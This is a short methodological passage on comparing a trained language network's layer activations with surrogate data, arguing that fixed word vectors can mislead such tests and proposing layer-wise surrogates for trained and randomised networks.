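Comparing the trained model's activations with a surrogate cannot by itself show whether their structure comes from training, because fixed word vectors can lead to a rejection of the null hypothesis even in a randomised, untrained network. A fairer comparison would build surrogates for each layer of both the trained and the randomised network. If the gap between real and surrogate data grew with depth only in the trained network, the extra structure would probably come from training.
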